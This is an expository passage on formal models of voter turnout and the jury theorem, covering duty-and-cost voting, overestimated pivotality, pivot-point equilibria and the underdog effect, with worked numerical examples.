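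### When only duty and cost count

Kaplow and Kominers therefore drop the pivotal term by setting P to zero, so a person votes if D exceeds C. The makeup of the voters then depends entirely on how people's preferred outcomes, D and C are related in the population. Kaplow and Kominers prove four propositions, which apply to any range of preferences, including a choice between two candidates.

The first generalises the case of equal turnout rates. If preferences are independent of D and C, then those who vote are representative of the electorate, so any voting rule that depends only on vote shares, such as majority rule, gives the same result as full turnout.

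The second proposition removes all restrictions on how preferences, duty and cost are related. For any distribution of preferences in the population, the voters can then have any other distribution. The proof constructs an example in which, among people with a given preference, the fraction with D above C is proportional to that preference's desired share of the voters divided by its actual share of the population. If 90 percent of the population favours A, B can still get 80 percent of the ballots if 80 percent of B's supporters and 2.2 percent of A's have D above C.

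Total turnout in this example is only 10 percent. The proposition does not fix the level of turnout, but extreme reversals require it to be low. With 90 percent support for A, B cannot win if more than 20 percent of the electorate votes. Kaplow and Kominers's claim that "anything is possible" is therefore too pessimistic for an election in which most people vote.

The third proposition covers a systematic link between preference and cost. If people with the same preference all have nearly the same D and C, then almost everyone in each group votes or almost no one does. Kaplow and Kominers illustrate this with preferences spread evenly from left to right and a net benefit of voting, D − C, that rises steadily towards the right, so everyone to the right of some cut-off votes and everyone else stays at home.

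If the far left is at 0, the far right at 1 and the cut-off at 0.3, turnout is 70 percent and the median voter is at 0.65 instead of 0.5. If everyone to the left of 0.6 favours A, she has 60 percent support in the population. But only her supporters between 0.3 and 0.6 vote, while all of B's supporters, from 0.6 to 1, do, so B wins with 57 percent of the ballots.

The net benefit of voting may depend on how extreme a person's views are, rather than on whether they lean left or right. If it is highest at both extremes, moderates stay home, and the result shifts towards whichever extreme is keener to vote. If people instead enjoy voting mainly for candidates close to their own views, those with the most extreme preferences can be under-represented in a race between two moderates.

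### Where unequal costs come from

Because this model leaves out the value of winning, small differences in convenience can decide an election that people care about a great deal. Suppose that the net benefit of voting is normally distributed on both sides, with a mean of 3 euros and a standard deviation of 10. Turnout is then 62 percent on both sides. If A's supporters live further from the polling stations, and the longer trip costs each of them an extra 5 euros, their turnout falls to 42 percent. The turnout ratio is 0.68, and A loses a large election unless more than about 59 percent of the electorate supports her.

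Distance can keep people from voting, and so can registration. A study by Rachana Bhatt, Evgenia Dechter and Richard Holden, which Kaplow and Kominers cite, found that the burden of registering deters otherwise eligible people from voting, especially those from low socioeconomic backgrounds. If poorer citizens lean towards one candidate, a registration rule that applies equally to everyone lowers turnout more among her supporters than among her opponent's.

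Higher income can also discourage voting, because an hour at the polls costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings, though people with rigid working hours or children to look after may find it harder to get away. Members of a close-knit group may feel a stronger duty to vote because of pressure from the group, and if they vote as a bloc, their candidate gains. Age may affect both free time and sense of duty, since retired people have fewer demands on their time and may have a stronger habit of voting. According to *Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation*, young, low-income, less-educated and minority voters were under-represented in the 2004 US presidential election.

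These differences produce a turnout gap between the candidates' supporters only if they are related to preference. If older people vote more than younger people but both age groups split the same way between A and B, turnout can still be equal among A's and B's supporters.

### Why higher turnout need not be more representative

In real electorates, some people also find it harder to vote for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a sick child or a late train. In their fourth proposition, Kaplow and Kominers model this by adding random amounts to everyone's D and C, with an average of zero and no relation to preference. As this variation grows without limit, it outweighs any systematic differences, and each person's net benefit becomes as likely to be positive as negative. Turnout in every group therefore tends to 50 percent, and the voters become representative.

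For an example with two candidates, let p = 0.55, and suppose that the net benefit of voting averages 0.50 euros among A's supporters and 1.50 euros among B's. If it is normally distributed on each side, increasing the standard deviation has the following effect:

| Standard deviation (euros) | Turnout of A's side | Turnout of B's side | Overall turnout | A's share of the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
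| 1 | 69% | 93% | 80% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 77% | 68% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 55% | 65% | 59% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 52% | 56% | 54% | 53.2% |

Overall turnout falls from 80 to 54 percent, and A goes from losing to winning. Turnout drops on both sides, but more on B's side, where it started further above one half.

The limit is unrealistic because it would give some people enormous voting costs and others negative ones. But the table shows that the winner can change well short of the limit, once the variation is several times larger than the average difference between the sides. That much variation is plausible if the average difference is small.

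People often assume that higher turnout makes voters more representative of the population. Kaplow and Kominers suggest two reasons for this assumption. First, at full turnout the voters are the whole population. Second, in simple cases the next people to join are moderates. In the left-to-right example, someone just below the cut-off of 0.3 is further left than anyone who already votes, so adding her moves the voters' median towards the population's.

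Get-out-the-vote campaigns can raise turnout while making voters less representative. According to a meta-analysis by Ryan Enos, Anthony Fowler and Lynn Vavreck, these campaigns tend to widen the turnout gap between people who were already likely to vote and people who weren't.

A reform can also change who votes without changing how many do. Patricia Funk found only a small, statistically insignificant rise in turnout after Switzerland introduced optional voting by mail. The reform made voting easier, but absence from the polling station no longer showed that someone hadn't voted, so social pressure to vote weakened, most of all in small communities. Kaplow and Kominers point out that the people who started voting because it was easier may well have had different political preferences from those who stopped because the pressure had weakened. If so, the reform could have changed election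 results despite hardly changing turnout.

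## What happens when voters overrate the chance that their vote decides?

When voters correctly judge their chance of being pivotal, almost no one but core voters votes in a large election. Real turnout is much higher, perhaps because people overrate that chance. Meir and Ghalme cite a field experiment in which people overestimated how likely a close result was, and they work out how such mistakes affect the jury theorem. They still assume that a person votes if her chance of being pivotal is at least her effective cost, but they replace the true chance with her own estimate.

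When voters overrate the chance that their vote decides, a large part of the electorate may vote, but the majority doesn't automatically regain its advantage. In many of these models, just enough of A's supporters vote to leave the race almost tied, even if A is far more popular. Whether A wins then depends on how quickly her lead shrinks as the electorate grows.

### Support functions and the equilibrium condition

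The model describes an electorate by two support functions. s_A(c) is the fraction of the whole electorate that favours A and has an effective cost of at most c, and s_B(c) is the same for B. At c = 0, the functions include only core voters. At c = 1, the highest cost the model allows, they include all of each candidate's supporters, so s_A(1) is the support share p and s_B(1) is 1 − p.

Ghalme and Meir (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, the first version of this work, give a simple example:

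$$s_A(c)=0.1+\frac{c}{2},\qquad s_B(c)=0.4$$

Candidate A has 60 percent support, but only a sixth of her supporters are core voters. Her other supporters have voting costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Candidate B has 40 percent support, all of it from core voters.

If everyone with a cost of up to c votes, the expected number of ballots n and the expected margin m (the leader's lead as a fraction of the ballots) are

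$$n(c)=N\,[s_A(c)+s_B(c)],\qquad m(c)=\frac{N}{n(c)}\,\big|s_A(c)-s_B(c)\big|$$

In the example, n is N(1 + c)/2 and m is |c − 0.6|/(1 + c).

Perceived pivotality is a function p(n, m), which Meir and Ghalme write with the same letter as the support share. It can take almost any form, as long as it is continuous and never rises when more people vote or when the expected margin widens. Everyone uses the same function, so there is a single cut-off c, and people vote if their cost is no higher than that. The cut-off is an equilibrium if

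$$c=p\big(n(c),\,m(c)\big)$$

If the estimate were higher than c, some people who planned to stay home would decide to vote, and if it were lower, some who planned to vote would stay home. At least one equilibrium always exists because the right-hand side is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, and the graph of such a function must meet the diagonal.

One estimate that Meir and Ghalme consider natural is 1/(m√n), capped at 1, where m is the expected margin and n is the number of voters. As the number of voters grows, this estimate falls at the same rate as the true chance of a tie in an even race, but it is much less sensitive to the margin. With 10,000 voters and an expected margin of 2 percent, the estimated chance of being pivotal is one half, while the true chance is about 1 in 930.

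### What happens to the estimate as the electorate grows

A larger electorate can affect perceived pivotality in several ways:

- It is **strongly vanishing** if it goes to zero as n grows, even when voters expect an exact tie. The true chance of being pivotal behaves like this.
- It is **tie-sensitive** if voters who expect an exact tie always put their chance of being pivotal at some fixed level q or higher, however many people vote.
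- It is **weakly vanishing** if it is tie-sensitive but still goes to zero for any fixed margin above zero.

Every estimate is either strongly vanishing or tie-sensitive, because p(n, 0) never rises as n grows and so must either fall to zero or level off above zero.

Tie-sensitivity is an understandable error if p(n, m) is meant to be a probability. Someone who hears that a race is too close to call may conclude that her vote matters without asking how many other people have heard the same thing. The estimate 1/(m√n) is weakly vanishing. It equals 1 in an expected tie, but at a margin of 2 percent it drops from 0.5 with 10,000 voters to 0.05 with a million.

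If voters' estimate of the chance that their vote decides is strongly vanishing and there are any core voters, only core voters vote in the limit. In the example, 40 percent of the electorate then votes for B and 10 percent votes for A. Weakly vanishing estimates allow other equilibria.

### Why the race ends nearly tied

Meir and Ghalme call a cost c* between 0 and 1 a pivot point if s_A(c*) = s_B(c*). If everyone with a cost of up to c* votes, the expected result is a tie. In the example, the only pivot point is 0.6, where each candidate gets the votes of 40 percent of the electorate. All of B's supporters and two thirds of A's vote at that point, which is the critical turnout ratio for a candidate with 60 percent support.

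Meir and Ghalme prove that, if perceived pivotality is weakly vanishing, equilibria in large electorates can only lie close to zero or close to a pivot point. (They assume that the support functions are smooth near the pivot points and cross only finitely often.)

If the cut-off is neither zero nor a pivot point, one candidate leads by a fixed fraction of the ballots. As the electorate grows, perceived pivotality therefore shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below the cut-off. Among those who planned to vote, the people with the highest costs then no longer think voting is worthwhile, so the cut-off is not an equilibrium.

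At a pivot point c* below q, however, the margin is zero and perceived pivotality is at least q, which is higher than the cut-off. Slightly to the right, at c* + δ, the margin is positive, so perceived pivotality is lower than the cut-off in a large enough electorate. Perceived pivotality must therefore equal the cut-off somewhere between c* and c* + δ, and that point is an equilibrium. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the equilibrium moves towards c* as the electorate grows. The same argument gives another equilibrium just to the left of c*.

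If the candidates also have different numbers of core voters, there is a trivial equilibrium close to zero. For an electorate of a million and the estimate 1/(m√n), the example has three equilibria:

| Cut-off | Expected votes for A | Expected votes for B | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 | 101,200 | 400,000 | B, almost certainly |
| 0.5970 | 398,500 | 400,000 | B |
| 0.6030 | 401,500 | 400,000 | A |

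A's lead would be 200,000 votes if everyone voted, but it is only about 1,500 in her best equilibrium. If she were further ahead, her supporters who find voting burdensome would think she could win without their votes.

A large election with a weakly vanishing estimate can therefore end in a landslide only in a trivial equilibrium. If such a landslide had high turnout, most of the voters would be core voters, who vote regardless of how likely they think their vote is to decide the election.

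The assumption that the support functions cross only at isolated points can be relaxed. If A and B have equal numbers of supporters at every cost in some range, the two functions coincide there. The right-hand equilibrium then approaches the upper end of the range, and the left-hand one approaches the lower end. If the range contains q, there is also an equilibrium at q in large electorates.

### Which equilibria are stable?

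An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out. Meir and Ghalme show that equilibria just to the right of a pivot point are stable in large electorates. If slightly more people plan to vote than in equilibrium, the number of ballots and the leader's margin both rise, so perceived pivotality falls and the voters with the highest costs drop out. If slightly fewer plan to vote, the margin narrows, perceived pivotality rises and some abstainers return.

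To the left of a pivot point, a small change in turnout grows. If a few more people than expected plan to vote at the cut-off of 0.5970, they narrow B's lead. Others then think their votes matter more and join them, until A overtakes B and the cut-off settles at 0.6030. If a few people drop out instead, B's lead widens, which discourages more of A's supporters, and turnout falls until almost only core voters are left.

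Ghalme and Meir compare this to markets for products that become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Such products often fail unless they reach a critical number of users, after which they take off. In the election, however, additional voters encourage others to vote only until the race is tied, and then discourage them.

A can therefore lose a large election even if most of her supporters would vote in a close race. If people initially believe that B is well ahead, A's supporters stay home, and their absence confirms that belief. Meir and Ghalme note that B gains from low turnout and A from high turnout.

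The stability result assumes that only a few people reconsider at a time. Suppose that in the electorate of a million the cut-off rises from 0.603 to 0.604. A's lead then grows from about 1,500 to 2,000 votes, and perceived pivotality drops to 0.45. If people drop out gradually, the lead soon shrinks back to its equilibrium value and the remaining voters stay. But if everyone responds to the same poll at once, all of A's supporters with costs above 0.45 drop out, which puts B ahead by about 10 percent of the ballots. In the next round perceived pivotality falls to 0.01, and nearly all of A's remaining supporters except the core voters drop out too. So the stable equilibrium may be quite fragile if people get their information from the same few polls.

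### How the speed of convergence decides the winner

As the equilibrium approaches a pivot point, the leader's margin m goes to zero. Her chance of winning is about Φ(m√n), so it depends on whether m shrinks faster or slower than 1/√n.

The number of ballots n is close to a fixed fraction of N near a pivot point, and the margin is roughly proportional to the distance between the equilibrium and the pivot point. (This requires the support functions to cross at an angle and not just touch.) Meir and Ghalme can therefore classify equilibria by how quickly that distance shrinks:

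| Distance from the pivot point | Leader's chance of winning as N grows |
|---|---|
| Shrinks more slowly than 1/√N | Tends to 1 |
| Shrinks in proportion to 1/√N | Tends to a constant between 1/2 and 1 |
| Shrinks faster than 1/√N | Tends to 1/2 |

Only the top row resembles Condorcet's theorem, and even there the candidate with more support overall doesn't always win. The leader is whoever is ahead near the relevant pivot point, and the support functions may cross more than once. Suppose that 20 percent of the electorate are core voters for A and 10 percent are core voters for B. Another 30 percent favour B and have costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, while the remaining 40 percent favour A and have costs spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.

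The candidates are then level at a cut-off of 0.13, where 40 percent of the electorate votes, and again at 0.7, where 80 percent votes. Just above 0.13, B is ahead because the next people to join are all his supporters. The equilibrium there is stable, and if convergence is slow, B's probability of winning approaches 1, even though 60 percent of the electorate favours A. Just above 0.7, A wins under the same condition.

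### The threshold for polynomial estimates

To find out how fast the margin shrinks, we need a formula for perceived pivotality. Meir and Ghalme use the family

$$p(n,m)=\min\left(q,\;m^{-\alpha}\,n^{-\beta}\right)$$

where α and β are positive numbers. The larger α is, the more strongly people respond to the expected margin, and β does the same for the number of voters. The estimate 1/(m√n) has α = 1 and β = 1/2.

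Close to a pivot point c*, the cut-off is about c*, and the number of ballots is about s*N, where s* is the fraction of the electorate that votes at the pivot point. The equilibrium condition becomes

$$c^*\approx m^{-\alpha}(s^*N)^{-\beta}$$

and solving for the margin gives

$$m\approx (c^*)^{-1/\alpha}\,(s^*N)^{-\beta/\alpha}$$

The margin therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−β/α). Multiplying it by √n, which is about √(s*N), gives

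$$m\sqrt{n}\approx (c^*)^{-1/\alpha}\,(s^*N)^{1/2-\beta/\alpha}$$

If α is greater than 2β, the exponent of N is positive, so m√n grows without bound and the leader's chance of winning tends to 1. If α is less than 2β, m√n tends to 0 and each candidate's chance tends to 1/2. If α equals 2β, the size of the electorate cancels out and the leader's chance tends to Φ((c*)^(−1/α)).

(The version of the paper that Meir and Ghalme published in 2026 prints the first two conditions the wrong way round in a table and in one sentence. This contradicts the paper's own formula for the margin and its own graph. Ghalme and Meir stated them correctly in 2024.)

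A stronger response to the margin helps the leader, even though this response keeps her supporters at home when her lead is comfortable. In equilibrium, perceived pivotality has to stay close to c* however large the electorate becomes. A larger electorate lowers perceived pivotality, and only a narrower margin can raise it again. A little narrowing is enough if people respond strongly to the margin, so the leader keeps more of her lead. If they respond weakly, the race has to become much closer before enough of them are willing to vote.

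Here is A's chance of winning in the right-hand equilibrium of the example for β = 1/2, so that the threshold is at α = 1:

| α | 10,000 people | 1 million people | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.1 | 0.988 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

The threshold becomes sharp only as the electorate grows without bound. With α = 0.8, A's chance of winning eventually falls to one half, but she still has a noticeable advantage in an electorate of 100 million.

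### A 60 percent majority and a 5 percent chance of losing

When α = 1 and β = 1/2, the equilibrium condition is c = 1/(m√n), so m√n = 1/c. In the electorate of a million, A's lead at the cut-off of 0.6030 is 1,485 votes out of about 801,500. That is 1.66 times the standard deviation of 895 votes, so she wins with a probability of about 0.95.

A larger electorate hardly changes this:

| Electorate | A's expected lead | Lead as a share of the ballots | A's chance, right-hand equilibrium | B's chance, left-hand equilibrium |
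|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 | 5% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 144 | 1.8% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1 million | 1,485 | 0.19% | 0.951 | 0.953 |
| 100 million | 14,900 | 0.02% | 0.952 | 0.952 |

A's chance of winning in the right-hand equilibrium tends to Φ(1/0.6), or 0.952, from below, and B's chance in the left-hand equilibrium tends to the same value from above. Ghalme and Meir prove that, in examples with straight-line support functions like these, B's chance in the left-hand equilibrium is always higher than A's in the right-hand one. The cut-off and the number of ballots are lower in the left-hand equilibrium. People with lower costs will vote even when they think they are less likely to be pivotal, so the race doesn't have to be quite as close.

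If everyone voted, A would be certain to win in all but the smallest of these electorates. Here she loses about one time in twenty even in the equilibrium that favours her, and that risk remains however large the electorate gets.

The limit of 0.95 depends on how much people overrate their votes, though not on the shape of the support functions away from the pivot point. Among voters who make this kind of mistake, a larger mistake helps the majority. If they halved their estimates, to 1/(2m√n), A would be only about 0.83 standard deviations ahead in a large electorate and would win with a probability of 0.80. If they instead divided them by ten, her chance would be 0.57, and if they doubled them, it would be above 0.999.

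The example also requires voters to greatly overestimate their chance of being pivotal. At A's equilibrium with a million people, the voter at the cut-off believes this chance is 60 percent, while the true chance of a tie is about 1 in 4,400. The error can be smaller if the burden of voting is small relative to the value of winning, because the pivot point is then much lower. The example is best read as an illustration of how the equilibria work, not as a description of what voters believe.

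### Voters who see only a few others

Tie-sensitivity might also come from limited information. Suppose each person observes k of the people who plan to vote and estimates the chance of a tie as if those k were the whole electorate. If k grows with the electorate, the estimate is strongly vanishing and only core voters take part in the limit. If k is fixed, perceived pivotality doesn't vanish, even when one candidate is well ahead, so equilibria need not lie near a pivot point.

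A can still lose. If k is 10, people put the chance of a tie at 25 percent in an even race and lower in any other, so in the 60/40 example none of A's supporters with a cost above 0.25 would ever vote. In the only equilibrium, the cut-off is about 0.05, and A gets votes from 12 percent of the electorate while B gets votes from 40 percent. The minority candidate wins by a wide margin in any large electorate. To win, A would need more supporters with low costs, or voters who overrated their influence even more.

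Osborne and Rubinstein (2003), in *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*, study a similar kind of voter without voting costs. Each person looks at what two or three randomly chosen others plan to do, takes this as an exact picture of the electorate, and votes only if the sample is tied. With a sample of two, this happens if the two people vote for different candidates or if both abstain. If v is the fraction of the electorate that votes, equilibrium requires

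$$v=2p(1-p)v^2+(1-v)^2$$

When 60 percent of the electorate favours A, the solution is a turnout of 42 percent. If everyone favoured A, turnout would be only slightly lower, at 38 percent. With a sample of three, turnout in the 60/40 electorate is about 37 percent. None of these figures depends on the size of the electorate.

A's and B's supporters draw their samples from the same population and follow the same rule, so they vote at the same rate. The ballots then represent the electorate, and the jury theorem holds. Mistaken estimates alone therefore don't favour either side. In the 60/40 example, B benefits because the two groups make the same mistaken estimate but have different voting costs.

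Seeing only a few others can also help people who share a goal but find becoming informed an effort. Michelini, Haret and Grossi, in *Group Wisdom at a Price*, study a group in which everyone wants the right decision, each voter is equally likely to be right, and each prefers to leave the effort to others. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.6 and will make the effort only if it raises the group's accuracy by at least 4 percentage points. Going from two voters to three raises accuracy by 4.8 points, but going from four to five raises it by only 3.5. If people know how many others vote, no more than three will vote in equilibrium, so the group's accuracy cannot exceed 0.648, however large the group is.

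Suppose people stand in a line and each sees only her immediate neighbours. Someone whose neighbours both abstain thinks she alone decides the outcome, so she votes. Someone with one voting neighbour abstains, because a second vote can only create a tie and doesn't improve accuracy. As a result, every third person votes. In a line of 300 people, 100 vote, and their majority decision is right with a probability of about 0.98. This probability approaches 1 as the line grows.

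The result depends on who sees whom. Michelini and colleagues find that it also holds for people in a circle and for some branching networks, but not for a star, in which everyone else sees only the person at the centre. In a star, the central person may be the only one who votes while the others rely on her, so the group is no more accurate than a single voter.

### Voters who care more about larger elections

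People who judge the chance of a tie correctly may also act as if they overrated it, if they care more about the result in a larger electorate. Meir and Ghalme's altruist model multiplies the value of winning by a factor f that grows with the size of the electorate. This has the same effect on turnout as multiplying the estimated chance of a tie by f (up to a cap of q).

In an even race, the true chance of a tie is proportional to 1/√n. If f grows more slowly than √n, it can't offset the falling chance of a tie, and only core voters vote in the limit. If f grows in proportion to √n, the losing side keeps a constant chance of winning. If f grows faster than √n but more slowly than exponentially, the leader near a pivot point wins with a probability that tends to 1. If f grew even faster, it would outweigh even the exponentially small chance of a tie in a lopsided race, so everyone with a cost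 of up to q would vote.

For someone who cares equally about every citizen, f would be proportional to n. Setting f equal to n, the equilibrium condition near a pivot point is approximately

$$c^*\approx n\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;e^{-nm^2/2}$$

and therefore

$$m\sqrt{n}\approx\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{c^*}\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\right)}$$

The right-hand side grows without limit, but extremely slowly. In the 60/40 example with a million people, A would lead by about 3,400 votes, or 3.8 standard deviations, and would win with probability above 0.999.

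So altruism can make the jury theorem hold even if voters make no mistake about probabilities. The race is still nearly tied, but not close enough to put the majority at serious risk of losing. The left-hand and trivial equilibria remain, however, and in this example B wins both.

If the candidates' popularity is uncertain, altruists don't need a near tie to make voting worthwhile. According to *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007), turnout among such voters can stabilise at a level such as 50 percent, because lower turnout makes each remaining vote more valuable. In Meir and Ghalme's model, the expected margin is known and votes become more valuable mainly when it narrows, which is why elections in the model end so close.

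### When the two sides judge the race differently

The near tie depends on everyone using the same correct estimate of n and m. People in the model may misjudge the chance that their vote decides the election at a given margin, but not the margin itself.

Suppose instead that A's supporters in the 60/40 example think their candidate is 5 percentage points further ahead than she is. They still keep dropping out until the race looks nearly tied to them. At that point A is almost 5 points behind, and she loses with near certainty in an electorate of a million. B's supporters are all core voters, so it doesn't matter what they think. An error this size is common in polls, and people who talk mostly to others on their own side could easily make a larger one.

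Meir and Ghalme show that an equilibrium still exists if each person estimates her chance of being pivotal in her own way. But no single cut-off then applies to everyone, and they leave open where the equilibria lie and which candidate wins in them.

Their results also describe the limit as the electorate grows, which may be a poor guide to an election of a particular size. Suppose costs in the 60/40 example are a thousand times lower, so that A's supporters outside the core have costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.001. If voting is 6 euros' worth of trouble to someone and victory is worth 10,000 euros, that person's cost is 0.0006, which is now the pivot point.

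With a million people, the true chance of a tie in an even race with 800,000 ballots is about 0.0009. This is higher than 0.0006, so an equilibrium exists near the pivot point even if everyone correctly estimates the chance that their vote decides, and A wins in that equilibrium with a probability of about 0.81. With 10 million people, the chance of a tie near the pivot point is at most 0.0003, so the equilibrium disappears and B wins with the votes of his core supporters.

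If people instead estimate their chance of being pivotal as 1/(m√n), the estimate is always above 0.001 in the electorate of a million. Everyone then votes, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, and A wins by 60 to 40. At these voting costs, near ties appear only in much larger electorates.

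## Can a smaller group win by voting at a higher rate?

In their main results, Meir and Ghalme assume that every voter has the same estimate of the chance that her vote decides the election. In fact, a vote for the likely loser decides the election more often than a vote for the likely winner, so the trailing candidate's supporters have more reason to vote. Economists call this the underdog effect.

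The effect shrinks a majority's lead, and if voting costs are nearly equal it can leave the election to chance. But when people know how popular the candidates are, it can't put the minority candidate ahead unless his supporters also care more about the result or find voting easier.

### Why a vote for the trailing side is more often pivotal

Suppose that each person votes for A with probability a and for B with probability b, independently of everyone else. One more vote for A matters if the others are tied or if A is one vote behind. One more vote for B matters if the others are tied or if A is one vote ahead. Making or breaking a tie is worth half a victory, so the chances that a vote for A or for B is pivotal are

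$$P_A=\tfrac12\Pr(\text{tie})+\tfrac12\Pr(A\text{ one behind}),\qquad P_B=\tfrac12\Pr(\text{tie})+\tfrac12\Pr(A\text{ one ahead})$$

The ties cancel when we compare the two, which leaves only the results that are one vote apart. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, give a short proof that matches these results in pairs. There are as many ways for k people to vote for A and k + 1 for B as there are for k + 1 to vote for A and k for B. The probability of the first result contains the factor $a^k b^{k+1}$, that of the second contains $a^{k+1}b^k$, and everything else is the same. Their ratio is b/a for every k, so

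$$\frac{\Pr(A\text{ one behind})}{\Pr(A\text{ one ahead})}=\frac{b}{a}$$

P_A is therefore larger than P_B exactly when A expects fewer votes than B. If A expects twice as many votes as B, then B is twice as likely to be one vote behind as one vote ahead. The proof works for an electorate of any size, and also if nobody knows the exact size.

The underdog here is the candidate expected to get fewer votes, even if that candidate has more supporters. If most of A's supporters stayed home and B took the lead, the effect would start to help A.

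### How much of the majority's lead survives?

Suppose that there are no core voters, that everyone values victory equally, and that effective costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both sides. The turnout rates r_A and r_B then equal P_A and P_B. The ratio of expected votes is then

$$\frac{a}{b}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P_A}{P_B}$$

In any equilibrium, A must be expected to get more votes than B. If B were expected to get at least as many, A's supporters would be at least as likely to be pivotal as B's, so they would vote at a rate at least as high. Since A has more supporters, A would then be expected to get more votes, contradicting the assumption.

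For large electorates, Krishna and Morgan use an approximation in which each extra vote in B's lead multiplies the probability of the result by √(b/a). Being one behind is thus √(b/a) times as likely as a tie for A, and being one ahead is √(a/b) times as likely. This gives

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B}\approx\frac{1+\sqrt{b/a}}{1+\sqrt{a/b}}=\sqrt{\frac{b}{a}}$$

and, after substitution,

$$\frac{a}{b}\approx\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2/3}$$

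A 2-to-1 majority in the electorate gets about 1.59 votes for each vote cast for B. Here are the results for several levels of support:

| Support share p | Turnout ratio r_A/r_B | Critical ratio | A's share of the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 53.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 56.7% |
| 0.667 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 61.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 67.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 81.2% |

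The turnout ratio is the cube root of the critical ratio, so it always lies between the critical ratio and 1. When A has 90 percent support, her supporters vote at less than half the rate of B's, but she still wins easily.

Hardly anyone votes in this model. In an electorate of a million with a 2-to-1 majority, A can expect about 118 votes and B about 74. With a hundred million people, A can expect about 206 and B about 130. In both cases A wins with a probability above 0.999, and Krishna and Morgan prove that this probability tends to 1 as the electorate grows. They also show that voting costs don't have to be uniformly distributed, because as turnout shrinks, only people with costs close to zero still vote, and any smooth distribution with a positive density near zero is approximately uniform there.

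### When the race becomes a toss-up

Suppose instead that everyone has the same effective cost, and that some but not all of each candidate's supporters vote. A voter and an abstainer on the same side can both be content with their choices only if voting is worth exactly what it costs. So P_A and P_B must both equal that cost. By the proof above, they are equal only if a = b. Turnout then completely offsets A's popularity, and each candidate wins half the time.

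In *False Consensus Voting and Welfare Reducing Polls*, the working paper behind their 2007 article, Goeree and Großer conclude that this is why accurate polls can do harm. Suppose one candidate has two-thirds support in an electorate of 10,000, nobody knows which one, and voting costs 1 percent of the value of winning. The two sides are in the same position, so they vote at the same rate. Only about 34 people vote, and the majority's candidate wins with probability of about 0.97.

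If a poll reveals that A is the more popular candidate, about 12 percent of her supporters and 24 percent of B's turn out. Almost 1,600 people then vote, and they split evenly on average. The poll therefore multiplies the total cost of voting by nearly fifty and reduces the majority's chance of winning to one half.

Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, shows that this conclusion depends on equal costs. If costs vary smoothly from zero upwards, an accurate poll narrows the margin, but in a large electorate the majority still wins almost surely. Luxen also finds that people have a reason to lie to pollsters. Someone who favours A can pretend to favour B, which makes A look weaker, encourages A's supporters and discourages B's. If everyone who answers a poll reasons like this, the poll can't convey any information in equilibrium. (In the laboratory, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017),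 in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, found that polls brought out more of the expected majority, the opposite of the underdog prediction.)

Even when voting costs differ, the majority loses its advantage in a large electorate if the lowest cost is above zero and is the same on both sides. Suppose costs run from 0.01 to 1. Nobody votes unless her chance of being pivotal is at least 0.01, so the number of voters can't grow beyond about 1,600. As the electorate grows, each candidate's votes come from supporters whose costs are barely above 0.01. The chance of being pivotal must then be almost equal for the two sides' supporters, and so must the candidates' expected votes.

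This table gives A's expected votes, B's expected votes and A's chance of winning when two thirds of the electorate favours A:

| Electorate | Costs from 0 to 1 | Costs from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 118 to 74; 0.999 | 313 to 291; 0.82 |
| 10 million | 161 to 101; above 0.999 | 687 to 674; 0.64 |
| 100 million | 206 to 130; above 0.999 | 792 to 790; 0.52 |

As the electorate grows, A becomes more likely to win in the middle column but loses her advantage in the last one. The two columns differ only in whether some people have voting costs arbitrarily close to zero. If there are such core voters, they outnumber everyone else in a large electorate, and the underdog effect hardly matters.

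Taylor and Yildirim (2010), in *A unified analysis of rational voting with private values and group-specific costs*, allow the two groups to have different voting costs. They find that in small electorates, the minority votes at a higher rate but the majority is more likely to win. As the electorate grows without bound, the people with the lowest voting cost in each group determine the outcome completely.

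A small difference between these lowest costs can therefore matter more than a large difference in popularity. Suppose the lowest cost is 0.011 among A's supporters and 0.010 among B's. In a very large electorate, P_A must be close to 0.011 and P_B close to 0.010. Since P_A/P_B is √(b/a), B gets about 1.21 votes for each of A's. B then has roughly 116 votes to A's 96 and wins with a probability of about 0.92. These figures don't depend on A's share of support, which could be 60 percent or 90.

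*Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities* (Campbell, 1999) is an early treatment of minorities that win large elections. Myatt places it among the models in which voters know how popular the candidates are. In such models, a minority can be decisive because its keenest members have lower voting costs, as in this example, or more at stake.

The underdog effect also occurs outside winner-take-all elections. In *(Don't) Make My Vote Count*, Faravelli and Sanchez-Pages (2012) study rules that mix majority rule with proportional representation, again assuming that voting takes everyone at least some minimum effort. If the minority is very small, its supporters vote at a higher rate than the majority's under every such mix. They explain this as a collective action problem: almost everyone wants A to win, so each of her supporters can leave the voting to the others.

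### A minority that cares more

So far everyone has valued victory equally. Let v_A be the average value of winning among A's supporters and v_B the average among B's, measured on the same scale as the cost of voting. People now vote if their cost is at most their own value times their chance of being pivotal. With uniform costs, the turnout rates are r_A = v_A P_A and r_B = v_B P_B, and the vote ratio in a large electorate becomes

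$$\frac{a}{b}\approx\left(\frac{p\,v_A}{(1-p)\,v_B}\right)^{2/3}$$

As the electorate grows, the probability that A wins tends to 1 if p·v_A is greater than (1 − p)·v_B. Each product is the total gain that a candidate's victory would bring to their supporters, divided by the size of the electorate. Krishna and Morgan call the result utilitarian because the candidate whose victory creates the larger total gain almost certainly wins a large election.

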